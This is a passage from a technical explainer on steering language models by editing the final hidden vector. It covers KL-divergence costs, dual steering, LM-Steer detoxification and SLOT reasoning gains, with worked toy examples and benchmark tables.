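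In tests on a real model, the lengths of the added vectors differed much more than their effects on the output. Entesari and colleagues steered LFM2.5-1.2B, a small open model, on 100 prompts and summed the KL divergence over all positions of responses of up to 512 tokens. The vectors found by AISP, the method of Kanai and colleagues, were 5.5 times as large overall as those from a plain gradient search (2,632 against 475), but their total KL divergence was less than twice as high (304 against 162). Entesari and colleagues use the variance estimate as a penalty in their own search method, MISVO.

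### How the effect reaches later tokens

In a standard decoder, no later position uses *h* as input. If a steered run and an unsteered run produce the same tokens, every later pre-logit vector is therefore identical in both, before any further addition. Entesari and colleagues rely in their proofs on the fact that, given the text so far, the vector added at one position affects only the probabilities at that position.

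Suppose the experimenter adds (0, 1) only at the first token of a response and then lets the toy model continue normally. Every response that begins with "dog" becomes 1.19 times as likely, and every response that begins with "cat" becomes 0.44 times as likely. The distribution of the text that follows any given first token doesn't change. The KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses is therefore still 0.062, even if the responses are a thousand tokens long.

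When the experimenter adds vectors at many positions, the divergences add up. The total is the sum, over positions, of the average one-token divergence, where the average is over the texts that the steered model writes. (The measurements on LFM2.5-1.2B used texts from the unsteered model, so they leave out the way steering changes which texts come up.)

Adding a vector at one position also changes the penalty for later vectors, because it changes the text that precedes them. Entesari and colleagues prove that the part of the gradient due to this indirect effect is at most proportional to the sum of the squared lengths of the later vectors. It is therefore negligible compared with the direct part when the vectors are small, but the result doesn't guarantee this when they are large.

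We can also calculate exactly how much more or less likely *u* makes any particular response. We run the model once over the text, compute the factor exp(Δ)/Σ*p*exp(Δ) for each token, and multiply the factors together. But experimenters usually want to know whether answers will be correct more often, or more polite. That depends on the total probability of an enormous number of possible responses, so in practice they have to generate some and check them.

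AISP always picks the token with the highest logit, so adding *u* directly affects the output only where it changes which token that is. With the preceding text held fixed, Kanai and colleagues found that this happened at only about 10% of positions early in the search, and more often later. They conclude that the early search stays close to the original model. Individual responses can still diverge quickly, even when *u* rarely changes the top token.

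Similar outputs at each step don't guarantee similar finished responses. If each token had an independent 10% chance of changing, about 88% of responses would differ from the original within the first 20 tokens. After the first change, the model would be continuing a different text. Kanai and colleagues point out that their measurement doesn't compare complete responses.

### Models that feed the vector back

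Some models feed the vector back in as an input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, which can reason for several steps without writing any tokens. During these steps, it uses the last hidden state, taken after the final normalization, in place of the next token's embedding. A vector added to *h* then passes through every block at the next position and affects the states that later positions attend to. Because no token is chosen between these steps, even a tiny addition has some effect on the later states.

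CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies alongside Coconut, learns its hidden steps from a teacher that reasons in words. *LaTER* (2026) creates a similar loop in existing reasoning models without training them. It maps the final state back into the input embedding space for several steps, and the model then reasons in text. Godey and Artzi's copying head is another exception.

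The later output depends on these hidden steps more for some tasks than for others. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and removed the hidden steps at test time. On grade-school arithmetic, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. On a task that involves following links in a graph, Coconut went from 98.0% to 97.8% and CODI stayed at 80.0%. A Coconut variant with a disrupted training schedule improved at arithmetic without the hidden steps, from 30.8% to 39.1%.

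Removing every hidden step is a much cruder intervention than adding a vector, and a model may solve the problem another way when the steps are missing. In a second test, Aswal and colleagues kept the steps but ran each model on a different problem, replacing the states at the hidden steps with those from the original problem. In arithmetic, this brought the output of Coconut and CODI closer to the original output than replacing the states at the prompt did. In the graph task, it had practically no effect. Editing *h* in such a model can therefore influence later text directly, but whether the effect is noticeable depends on what the model has learned to do with the vector.

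### One vector for the whole response, or one for each position

SLOT adds the same vector at every position of a response. This shifts each vocabulary token's logit by the same amount at every position, which is equivalent to giving the output head a fixed bias for each token.

Adding the same vector can affect the output probabilities differently depending on *h*. In the toy model, adding (0, 1) to *h* = (2, 1) mostly raised the probability of "the", as the experimenter intended. If another text gives *h* = (−1, 2), "dog" is already the most likely word, and adding the same vector mostly promotes "dog" instead, raising it from 0.560 to 0.657 while "the" rises only from 0.206 to 0.242.

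Sinii and colleagues observed this dependence on context in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They added their trained last-layer vector at every position, but the largest changes in probability were concentrated at the first generated token. (They add it before the final normalization, so the exact shift also varies with the residual stream.)

A constant vector continues to be added after it has had its intended effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, starting the answer with the word "Step" gave better results under greedy decoding than adding the trained vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens, which a single opening word doesn't do.

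Kanai et al. and Entesari et al. instead use a separate vector for each position. For a 512-token response from Llama 3 8B, whose *h* has 4,096 entries, this takes about 2.1 million numbers. These vectors can make a word more likely at the start of a response without doing so later. But each vector is fixed for its position, whatever the text. If the tenth token changes, the vector for the eleventh stays the same, even though it may have been useful only after the original tenth token.

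RE-Control avoids this problem by calculating each vector from the current *h*, using a separately trained network that estimates the eventual reward. The vector therefore changes with what the model has just written. Training the network requires data, which according to Kanai and colleagues was collected from 349,000 prompts.

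## Can one concept be changed here without disturbing the rest?

After the words "He is my", a model might assign most of its probability to "father", some to "friend" and very little to "mother". If an experimenter wants to change only the gender of the relative, the probability of "father" should move to "mother", and the probability of "friend" should not change.

Editing the pre-logit vector *h* can come fairly close to changing one concept without disturbing the rest, at least for concepts that show in a single token, such as gender or verb tense. Simply adding a vector that represents the concept often raises the probability of unrelated words. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called dual steering that reduces this side effect.

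### A direction for each concept

According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts such as gender or language correspond to directions in a model's vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes this precise for *h* and the unembedding matrix *W*. It defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. If the hypothesis holds, subtracting the first word's row of *W* from the second's gives roughly the same direction for every pair.

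Adding a concept's direction to *h* can change other concepts. Suppose the unembedding rows are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 1) for "queen", (0, 1) for "King" and (1, 2) for "Queen". The gender direction is then (1, 1) and the capitalization direction is (0, 1). Adding the gender direction to *h* raises the logit of "queen" by 2 relative to "king", but it also raises "King" by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead raises "queen" by 1 and leaves "King" level with "king".

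To find vectors like (1, 0), Park, Choe and Veitch start from concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Gender and capitalization are separable because words exist for all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because the same word can't undergo both changes. The vector for one concept should have a dot product of zero with the row direction of every concept separable from it.

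Nobody can list enough concepts to solve for this directly. The researchers instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one concept barely helps predict its value for a separable concept. They then need only the covariance matrix *C* of the rows of *W*, with every token counted equally. The causal inner product of two concept directions *a* and *b* is *a*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*b*, which should be zero for separable concepts, and the vector to add for concept *a* is *C*⁻¹*a*. (The assumption also permits other matrices, but this is the simplest.) In the four-word example, *C*⁻¹(1, 1) is (4, 0), which points in the right direction.

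As described earlier, two models with identical predictions can have different angles between their rows. The causal inner product also avoids this problem, because the linear map that converts one model's rows into the other's changes *C* too, and the two changes cancel. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalizes this point by treating the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

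Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, with 4 to 63 word pairs each. The pairs lined up much better than random pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". They also added the gender vector to *h* for prompts where "king" was the most likely next word, such as "Long live the". The log-ratio of "queen" to "king" rose, while the log-ratio of "King" to "king" stayed about the same.

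*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the framework to concepts without an opposite, such as being an animal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to contrasts between languages.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, argues that this happens "practically everywhere", including where it shouldn't. Most vectors unrelated to capitalization would probably pass the "King" test for the same reason. The stronger evidence is that related concepts, such as different verb forms, did overlap, and that in Gemma-2B the causal inner product showed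 the pattern while the ordinary dot product did not.

Even when the method works as intended, it controls only the differences between logits. Adding a large amount of the gender vector after "Long live the" brought "lady", "woman" and "women" into the top five. Adding it after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" made "woman" more likely than "queen". An ideal edit would have moved the probability of "king" to "queen". Park and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that a constant difference between two logits doesn't determine either word's probability, because the softmax total includes every other word.

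### How probability leaks to other words

The leak occurs even in a model with three words. Let the row of *W* be (1, 0) for "father", (0, 1) for "mother" and (0, 0) for "friend", and let *h* be (2, −2). The "mother" row minus the "father" row, (−1, 1), is a perfect linear probe for gender here, because its dot product with *h* is the log-ratio of the two words' probabilities. Suppose the experimenter wants to make the two words equally likely.

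| Edit | New *h* | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −2) | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| Add 2 × (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Dual steering | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.117 |
| Add 4 × (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 |

In the second row, the probability of "friend" almost triples, although its logit is still 0. "Father" loses more probability than "mother" gains, because "mother" started so much lower, and the difference goes to "friend". If the experimenter keeps adding the same vector, "mother" rises to the probability "father" started with, and "friend" falls back to 0.117.

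Park and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-3-4B. For one text, ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", the model predicted a verb such as "maintain" or "operate". They steered it towards the third-person forms "maintains" and "operates". Partway through this shift, plain addition gave a lot of probability to unrelated tokens, such as "to".

### A second set of coordinates

Dual steering relies on a second way to describe the same prediction. Let *A*(*h*) be the logarithm of the softmax total, log Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ). Its gradient is the average row of *W*, weighted by the model's probabilities:

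φ(*h*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × (row *i*)

The vector φ is the dual coordinate of *h*, and *h* is the primal coordinate. Each determines the other if the differences between rows span all dimensions. In the three-word model, φ is (0.867, 0.016). These are the probabilities of "father" and "mother", since the row for "friend" is zero.

KL divergence has a simple form in these terms:

KL(old, new) = *A*(*h*new) − *A*(*h*old) − φ(*h*old) · (*h*new − *h*old)

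The right side is a Bregman divergence, the gap at the new point between *A* and its tangent plane at the old point. For the move from (2, −2) to (0, 0), it is 1.099 − 2.143 + 1.702, or 0.658. The order of the arguments matters, and the previous section used the reverse, KL(new, old).

The midpoint between two texts depends on which coordinates we average. Park and colleagues compared midpoints between a text that called for "Paris" and one that called for "Berlin". Averaging the two values of *h* made words that fitted both texts, such as "the" and "called", more likely and the city names less likely. When they averaged the values of φ instead, both city names kept a good share of the probability. They describe this second result as a mixture of the two distributions, but only its average row has to match the mixture's, because the softmax bottleneck may prevent the model from producing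 the mixture itself.

A probe β belongs with φ and the rows of *W*, because all of them are things we multiply by *h*. If we measured the first entry of *h* in units half as large, its value would double, but the first entry of β, of φ and of every row would halve. Adding β to *h* would then give different predictions depending on the units. Adding β to φ would not, and this is what dual steering does:

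φ(*h*new) = φ(*h*old) + *t*β

In the three-word model, adding 0.425 × (−1, 1) to φ gives (0.441, 0.441). The probability of "mother" rises by exactly as much as that of "father" falls, and "friend" stays at 0.117. The corresponding change to *h* is (−0.67, 3.33). Dual steering therefore still amounts to adding a vector to *h*, but the vector depends on the initial value of *h*.

### Why this is the least disruptive edit

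Park and colleagues prove two results. The first is that, among all *h*new with a required probe score, β · *h*new = *c*, dual steering leads to one with the lowest KL(old, new), if one exists. The proof uses the gradient of KL(old, new) with respect to *h*new, which is φ(*h*new) − φ(*h*old). At the lowest point on the plane β · *h* = *c*, this gradient must be perpendicular to the plane, so it must be a multiple of β.

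The second result says that this edit also changes the off-target distribution as little as possible. That distribution treats each pair, such as "father" and "mother", as one item ("parent") and keeps every other word separate. The result needs two assumptions:

- The probe is valid everywhere. The probability of the concept is a logistic function of β · *h*, so every *h* with the same probe score gives the same concept probability.
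- The distribution factors by concept. The probability of "mother" is the probability of "parent" times the probability of "female", and the same probability of "female" applies to every other pair, such as "uncle" and "aunt".

The KL divergence then splits in two:

KL(old, new) = (old probability of all pairs) × (KL of the concept) + (KL of the off-target distribution)

Fixing the probe score fixes the first term, so minimizing the total minimizes the off-target change.

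Plain addition is optimal too, but for KL(new, old). In that version the first term contains the *new* probability of all the pairs, so an edit can lower the total by moving probability out of the pairs altogether. The three-word model shows the trade when "father" and "mother" end up equally likely:

| Measure | Edit | Concept term | Off-target term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(old, new) | Plain addition | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
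| KL(old, new) | Dual steering | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| KL(new, old) | Plain addition | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.04 |
| KL(new, old) | Dual steering | 1.17 | 0 | 1.17 |

The second measure is smaller when the edit makes the other two words equal by giving a third of the probability to "friend". A small KL(new, old), the penalty that Entesari and colleagues use, therefore does not guarantee that an edit leaves unrelated words alone.

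The off-target term is exactly zero here because two dimensions are enough to set the probabilities of three words freely. A real model's vector has too few dimensions to do this for the whole vocabulary, so even the best edit will usually disturb other words somewhat.

### When the model is nearly certain

An experimenter can only set φ to values inside the region that the rows enclose, because φ is an average of those rows. In the three-word model, neither entry of φ can be negative and their sum can't exceed 1.

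Park and colleagues therefore move *h* in many small steps. A small change Δ*h* changes φ by about *F*Δ*h*, where *F* is the Fisher matrix from the previous section (the covariance of the rows under the model's current probabilities). They choose each step by solving *F*Δ*h* = εβ for a small ε. At the start of the three-word example, this step raises the logit of "mother" about 55 times as much as it lowers the logit of "father", because "mother" is 55 times less likely.

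Dual steering looks much like the older causal inner product method, which gives the vector *C*⁻¹*a*, where *C* is what *F* would be if every token were equally likely. The causal inner product therefore uses the same correction for all texts, while dual steering recalculates the correction at every step from the plausible next tokens.

The equation has no solution if the model is nearly certain. When practically all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains the direction from one to the other but almost nothing of the direction from "father" to "mother". This happens often, so the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix *I*:

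(*F* + α*I*)*v* = β

They then move *h* a fixed distance along *v* and repeat, with α = 0.005. Where *F* is close to zero, *v* points along β, and the method behaves like plain addition. The first steps spread the probability over more words, including some that express the target concept, and *F* then becomes informative. Measurements in Gemma fit this account. The changes in φ aligned poorly with β at first, then much better, then worse again near the end, as the model became certain of the new words.

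The procedure takes far more computation than adding a vector. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so at each step the researchers calculate *F* from only the 20,000 most likely ones and solve the equation approximately in 20 iterations. Leaving out the other tokens made practically no difference to the matrix.

### Tests on Gemma-3-4B

The language-model experiments tested changes from English words to French and from a verb's base form to the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense. Park and colleagues collected more than 300 token pairs and drew texts from C4, a large set of web pages. They kept positions where the three most likely tokens all expressed the same side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

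For each concept, they used the difference in average *h* between texts expressing its two sides as one probe, and the difference in average φ as the other. Both probes separated the two kinds of text well. They then steered new texts along each probe, by plain addition and by dual steering, until the probability of the target form within the pairs reached 0.9999.

At each level of that probability, they compared three side effects: how much total probability the pairs kept, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, and how far off-target items moved in the ranking. With the φ-based probe, dual steering did better on all three. It had the same advantage in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, for changes such as "carrot" to "broccoli".

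With the probe made from average values of *h*, plain addition often did about as well on the first two measures, but it still shifted the rankings more. The paper's explanation is that the leak disappears if the pairs keep their total probability. This happens when the model is already almost certain that the next word is one from the pairs, and the added vector raises all of those words above the neutral ones.

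This exception matters in practice because many steering vectors are differences between average hidden states. Dual steering helps most when an experimenter has only a probe's weights or a direction made from rows of *W*.

### A learned matrix instead of a vector

In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) also make the added vector depend on *h*, but learn the dependence from examples. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces *h* with *h* + ε*Mh*, where *M* is a square matrix and ε sets the strength. They train *M* so that a positive ε makes texts with the desired style more likely and, where they have examples of the opposite style, a negative ε makes those more likely. For GPT-2 Large, *M* has 1.6 million entries, 0.2% of the model's size.

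Multiplying *h* by a matrix can make changes that adding a fixed vector can't. In the three-word model, the right matrix *M* swaps the two entries of *h*, which turns "father" into "mother" and "mother" into "father". Adding a fixed vector that turns "father" into "mother" would only make "mother" more probable where it was already the prediction.

Han and colleagues prove that an LM-Steer can convert between any two distributions over texts of limited length. Their proof chooses the values of *h*, the rows and the matrix together, so it doesn't show that a suitable matrix exists for an already trained model.

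The main test used 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. An automatic classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1. The "fixed bias" in the table is a learned constant added to each token's logit, which can reproduce the effect of adding any fixed vector to *h*. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent writing.

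| Model | Average highest toxicity | Probability of a score above 0.5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, unchanged | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| GPT-2 Large, fixed bias | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, LM-Steer | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

DExperts compares the predictions of two additional models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. LM-Steer beat it on all three measures. But the fixed bias achieved most of LM-Steer's reduction in toxicity and produced more predictable text, so detoxification here depended largely on avoiding certain words regardless of context.

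The matrix has a clearer benefit for sentiment. When the goal was to make continuations of negative prompts positive, 41% were positive with LM-Steer, compared with 26% with the fixed bias and 36% with DExperts. When the goal was to make continuations of positive prompts negative, 55% stayed positive with LM-Steer and 74% with the fixed bias, but DExperts did better than both, at 36%.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) tested LM-Steer on prompts about social groups, tuning its strength for each model with a limit on perplexity. The toxicity columns give the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

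| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.37 | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 | 0.47 | 41.7% | 40.8% |

The drop in MMLU scores is a direct sign that more than toxicity changed, and Falcon's perplexity also rose from 10.7 to 29.1. UniDetox, which fine-tunes the model on specially generated text, reduced toxicity to about 0.3 in all three models at its stronger setting. It also lowered MMLU scores, and in LLaMA2-7B it lowered them more than LM-Steer did.

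In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that strong steering at earlier layers reduced toxicity more than LM-Steer did in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, but it made nearly all of GPT-2's text incoherent. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (2025) reports small gains from a different change at the output layer, with toxicity falling from 41.9 to 38.6 in one version of Llama 2 and from 41.6 to 41.1 in another. LM-Steer remains a standard baseline, for example in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026).

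### Mixed probes and longer concepts

A probe can pick up more than the concept it is meant to detect. Park, Choe and Veitch give the example of training data in which French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe for French could then partly measure gender, and steering along its direction would make male words more likely. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) also warns that features correlated with a concept can contain information about it. Dual steering doesn't solve this, because it finds the least disruptive way to raise the probe's score, whatever the score measures. Directions made from word pairs are less susceptible to such correlations.

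The probes in the Gemma experiments violated the theorem's first assumption. At the same probe score, dual-steered vectors usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural texts did, so the score alone didn't determine the concept. Dual steering still disturbed other words less than plain addition did, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it disturbs them as little as possible.

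LM-Steer's matrix shows similar mixing. Han and colleagues listed the words most closely associated with the directions that their detoxification matrix changes most. Most were insults, but the list for one direction also included "disabled", "Republicans" and "Jeb". They also found that their controls for sentiment and toxicity affected each other, perhaps because negative comments are more often toxic.

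Most of the concepts in these experiments can be expressed by the choice of one token, but even some simple words don't fit that format. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so *W* has no row for the whole word, and Park, Choe and Veitch had to leave such words out. The French word "est" is a single token, but it also begins "estuary" and "estrogen", so making it more likely doesn't necessarily produce French. Han and colleagues say that LM-Steer suits conditions related to wording but is limited for sentence structure or persuasion that involves logical reasoning. Politeness and honesty have no obvious list of token pairs, and without one there is no defined off-target distribution for an edit to preserve.

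The theorem and the Gemma tests also cover only a single next-token prediction. A perfect edit after "He is my" would produce "He is my mother". Because "He" is still in the text, the model then has to continue from a sentence that contradicts itself.

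## Why can one added vector improve a model's reasoning scores?

Adding a vector to the pre-logit vector *h*, or to the residual stream just before it, can raise scores on mathematics and science tests, probably because changing one early word can redirect the rest of the solution. In the most closely analysed case, starting the answer with the word "To" alone gives about three quarters of the vector's gain.

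### Fitting a vector to the prompt

*SLOT* fits a new vector δ to each prompt. The model processes the prompt once and stores *h* at every position. *SLOT* then adjusts δ so that adding it to every stored *h* makes the prompt's own tokens more probable. It starts δ at zero and normally takes three steps with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent. Each step needs only the multiplication by *W*, not another pass through the blocks. Finally, it adds the finished δ to *h* at every position of the response and discards δ before the next prompt.

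At each step, AdamW changes each entry of δ by roughly the learning rate, here 0.01, regardless of the gradient's size. So after three steps, no entry is much larger than 0.03.

We can also work out the direction. At one position in the prompt, the log-probability of the token that came next rises fastest when *h* moves along

(row of that token) − φ

where φ is again the probability-weighted average row of *W*. Adding up these differences over the prompt gives the overall direction. It tends to favour tokens that the prompt contains more often than the model expected, and tokens with similar rows.

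The second group can gain more than the first. If the toy model's prompt continues with "dog", the direction is (0, 1) − (0.90, 0.75) = (−0.90, 0.25). Adding it raises the logit of "dog" by 0.25 and the logit of "ran" by 0.90, although "ran" isn't in the prompt.

A small δ changes the log-probability of a response by about δ · *g*, where *g* is the sum of the same differences over the response's tokens. Fitting δ to the prompt therefore makes a correct answer more likely if the model gives too little probability to similar words in the prompt and the answer, but it raises the probability of a wrong answer with the same wording just as much.

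*SLOT* argues that a model will follow an unusual prompt better if it predicts the prompt better. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea without editing *h*. It fits the input by training small matrices inside the model, and reports improvements of at least 20% when adapting models to specialist knowledge.

### How large are the gains?

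On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, *SLOT* raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 57.54% to 66.19%. That is 114 more correct answers out of 1,319, too many to be due to chance. It also raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model trained to reason at length, from 65.66% to 68.69% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, which is six more correct answers out of 198.

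The paper also tests twelve models, including this one, on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average gain (points) | Models that rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 6.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.9 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.45 | 8 | 1 | 3 |

The gain is smallest on the benchmark with the most questions. On AIME24, the average gain is about two problems per model. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce eleven rises and no falls, but the size of each gain is very uncertain, and the paper gives no error bars.

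SLOT's tuning experiment shows how uncertain these scores are. With three steps and a learning rate of 0.01, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 30.00% on AIME24 in the main results but 26.67% in the tuning experiment, the same as without SLOT. The best of the 20 settings scored 40.00%, but the highest of 20 scores on the same 30 problems is likely to look good even if most of the differences are noise.

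On C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, SLOT raised the older Qwen-7B's average score only from 62.64 to 63.69. The score on hard questions rose from 36.22 to 44.77, and science and engineering also improved. But the humanities fell from 68.60 to 67.39 and the "other" category from 59.22 to 57.75, while social science stayed the same. A small shift between the four answer letters can change a multiple-choice score without any reasoning, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that SLOT helps specifically with reasoning.

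### Better reasoning, longer answers or better formatting?

*SLOT* reports which tokens the vector promotes and suppresses in Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. "Reasoning", "think" and "thinking" are among the tokens it promotes most. It suppresses digits and words such as "should" and "will", and it suppresses the end-of-text token most. The paper concludes that the vector encourages the model to reason more thoroughly and for longer.

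A less interesting explanation is that δ reflects the text of the prompts it was fitted to. The prompts used a popular reasoning template, and such templates typically contain the words "think" and "reasoning". Fitting δ to the prompts would promote these words whether or not they helped. The end-of-text token never appears in the middle of a question, so the fit also lowers any probability the model gave it there.

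Longer answers probably explain little of the gain. Answering 30 GSM8K questions took 161 seconds without SLOT and 174 seconds with five fitting steps, an 8% increase that includes the fitting time. This is only a rough check, because the times also went up and down between settings, but it suggests that the answers didn't get much longer. Scores can also rise when answers get shorter. In *Beyond Confidence*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the prompt. One version raised average accuracy in all three general-purpose models they tested while making responses 28% shorter on average.

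Formatting has more support as an explanation. The GSM8K prompt specified separate tags for the reasoning and the answer, but Qwen2.5-7B often failed to use them. As the number of fitting steps increased from zero to five, the shares of correctly formatted responses and correct answers rose together. The paper doesn't separate gains from better formatting and gains from better reasoning, so we can't tell how many of the 114 extra correct answers had been right before but in the wrong format.

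Some of the original answers were wrong, so formatting doesn't explain the whole improvement. In one question, twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than six plates at $6,000 each. The unmodified model wrote that it would work out the price of the plates and use it to find the price of a cup, then answered $100 without doing so. With SLOT, it subtracted $1,200 from the plates' total of $36,000 and divided by 240 cups to get the correct answer, $145.

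In another example, about feeding ducks, the unmodified model again described a plan and skipped the last calculation. With SLOT it got the right answer, 5 pounds a day, although it wrote "35 pounds/week * 7 days/week" where it should have divided. These examples suggest that the vector gets the model to write out steps it would otherwise only announce, which would also fit the lower logit for "will". But the paper includes only three examples, chosen to show the method working.

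### Later tests of SLOT

Gu and colleagues came closest to an outside replication when they used SLOT as a baseline for their own method. The table gives accuracy without and with SLOT. The average covers five benchmarks, including the two shown separately.

| Model | Average | AMC23 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.0 → 28.9 | 34.7 → 47.2 | 8.8 → 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.2 → 39.2 | 44.4 → 56.2 | 12.9 → 29.4 |
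| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.0 → 27.7 | 24.7 → 23.8 | 22.1 → 22.8 |

Some of these numbers may not be new measurements. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the SLOT scores on MATH-500 and GPQA match those in the original paper to the last digit shown. AMC23 and Minerva Math were not in the original paper, so their scores are better evidence. On both, the two Qwen mathematics models gain a lot, while Llama gains practically nothing.

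The size of a gain also depends on the unmodified model's score, which varies between papers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, *SLOT* reports 25.76% without the vector, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 32.83% with it. Gu and colleagues measured 31.8% for the unmodified model, and from that baseline the gain would be about one point instead of seven.

*Model Whisper* (Kang, Shi and Chen, 2025) reuses SLOT's published gains without rerunning the method. It lists SLOT's gain of 1.2 points on MATH-500 beside its own method's gain of 23.4, but SLOT's baseline was 57.6% and its own was 51.0%. Its method also learns from all the test questions together (without the answers), whereas SLOT learns from one question at a time.

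One criticism of SLOT is that it changes only the final computational step and leaves the rest of the model's reasoning unguided. This is true within a single prediction, but the added vector can still influence later reasoning through the tokens it changes.

### A trained vector that says "To"

Sinii and colleagues provide the best evidence for this route. They trained one vector for each block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with only one vector active at a time and the model's own weights fixed. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers. The update then made solutions that scored above their problem's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

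The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Sampled" means drawing tokens at temperature 1, as in training.

| Setup | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector after the last block | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector after the next-to-last block | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
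| Training all the weights | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

When Qwen's answers are sampled, adding the last-layer vector just before the final normalization closes 51% of the gap in reasoning scores between the unmodified model and full training.

Sinii and colleagues compared the vector with the rows of *W*. The closest row was the one for "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. In a test on 1,000 problems, the vector increased next-token probabilities most for "To" as the first word of the response.

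The model also improved without the vector when each prompt ended with "To", so that the model had to continue from that word. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Training on a different set of problems again produced a vector that promoted "To".

The Llama result is much weaker. When tokens are sampled, the last-layer vector closes only about a fifth of the gap, and it has no real effect with greedy decoding. The tokens closest to it are variants of "final" and "Step", with a cosine similarity of at most 0.12. It mainly promotes "Step" at the start of the response, and adding that word to the prompt also helps.

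### How one word can be worth ten points

Suppose a vector affects only the first token. Let *q* be the probability that the response starts with "To". Then

accuracy = *q* × (accuracy after "To") + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy after other openings)

The vector changes *q* but not the model's accuracy after either opening. Suppose a model solves 50% of problems when it starts with "To" and 20% otherwise. If it starts with "To" 10% of the time, its overall accuracy is 23%. Raising the logit of "To" by 4.4 relative to the others increases *q* to 90% and overall accuracy to 47%. No shift can raise overall accuracy above 50%, because the model doesn't get better at continuing from either opening.

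Adding "To" to the prompt sets *q* to 1. The remaining quarter of the real vector's gain must come from something else, such as its effect on later tokens.

The best opening evidently depends on the model and the prompt, and "To" is not special in itself. In all three examples printed in *SLOT*, the wrong solution starts with "To", and in two of them the correct one starts with "First, let's calculate" instead. These examples come from Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't the mathematics version, and from a different prompt.

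SLOT may also shift the logits more for the first response token than for later ones. The code printed in the paper adds δ twice when the model predicts that token and once at each later position. If the experiments used this code, the logit shift was twice as large at the position where Sinii and colleagues found the largest effect.

### What the last block adds

A vector added after the next-to-last block does better than one added after the last block. To find out whether the final block's attention or its MLP is responsible, Sinii and colleagues took the trained vector and added it at later points in the final block:

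| Where the vector enters | What can still respond to it |
|---|---|
| Before attention (as trained) | Attention, MLP and unembedding |
| Between attention and the MLP ("skip-attention") | MLP and unembedding |
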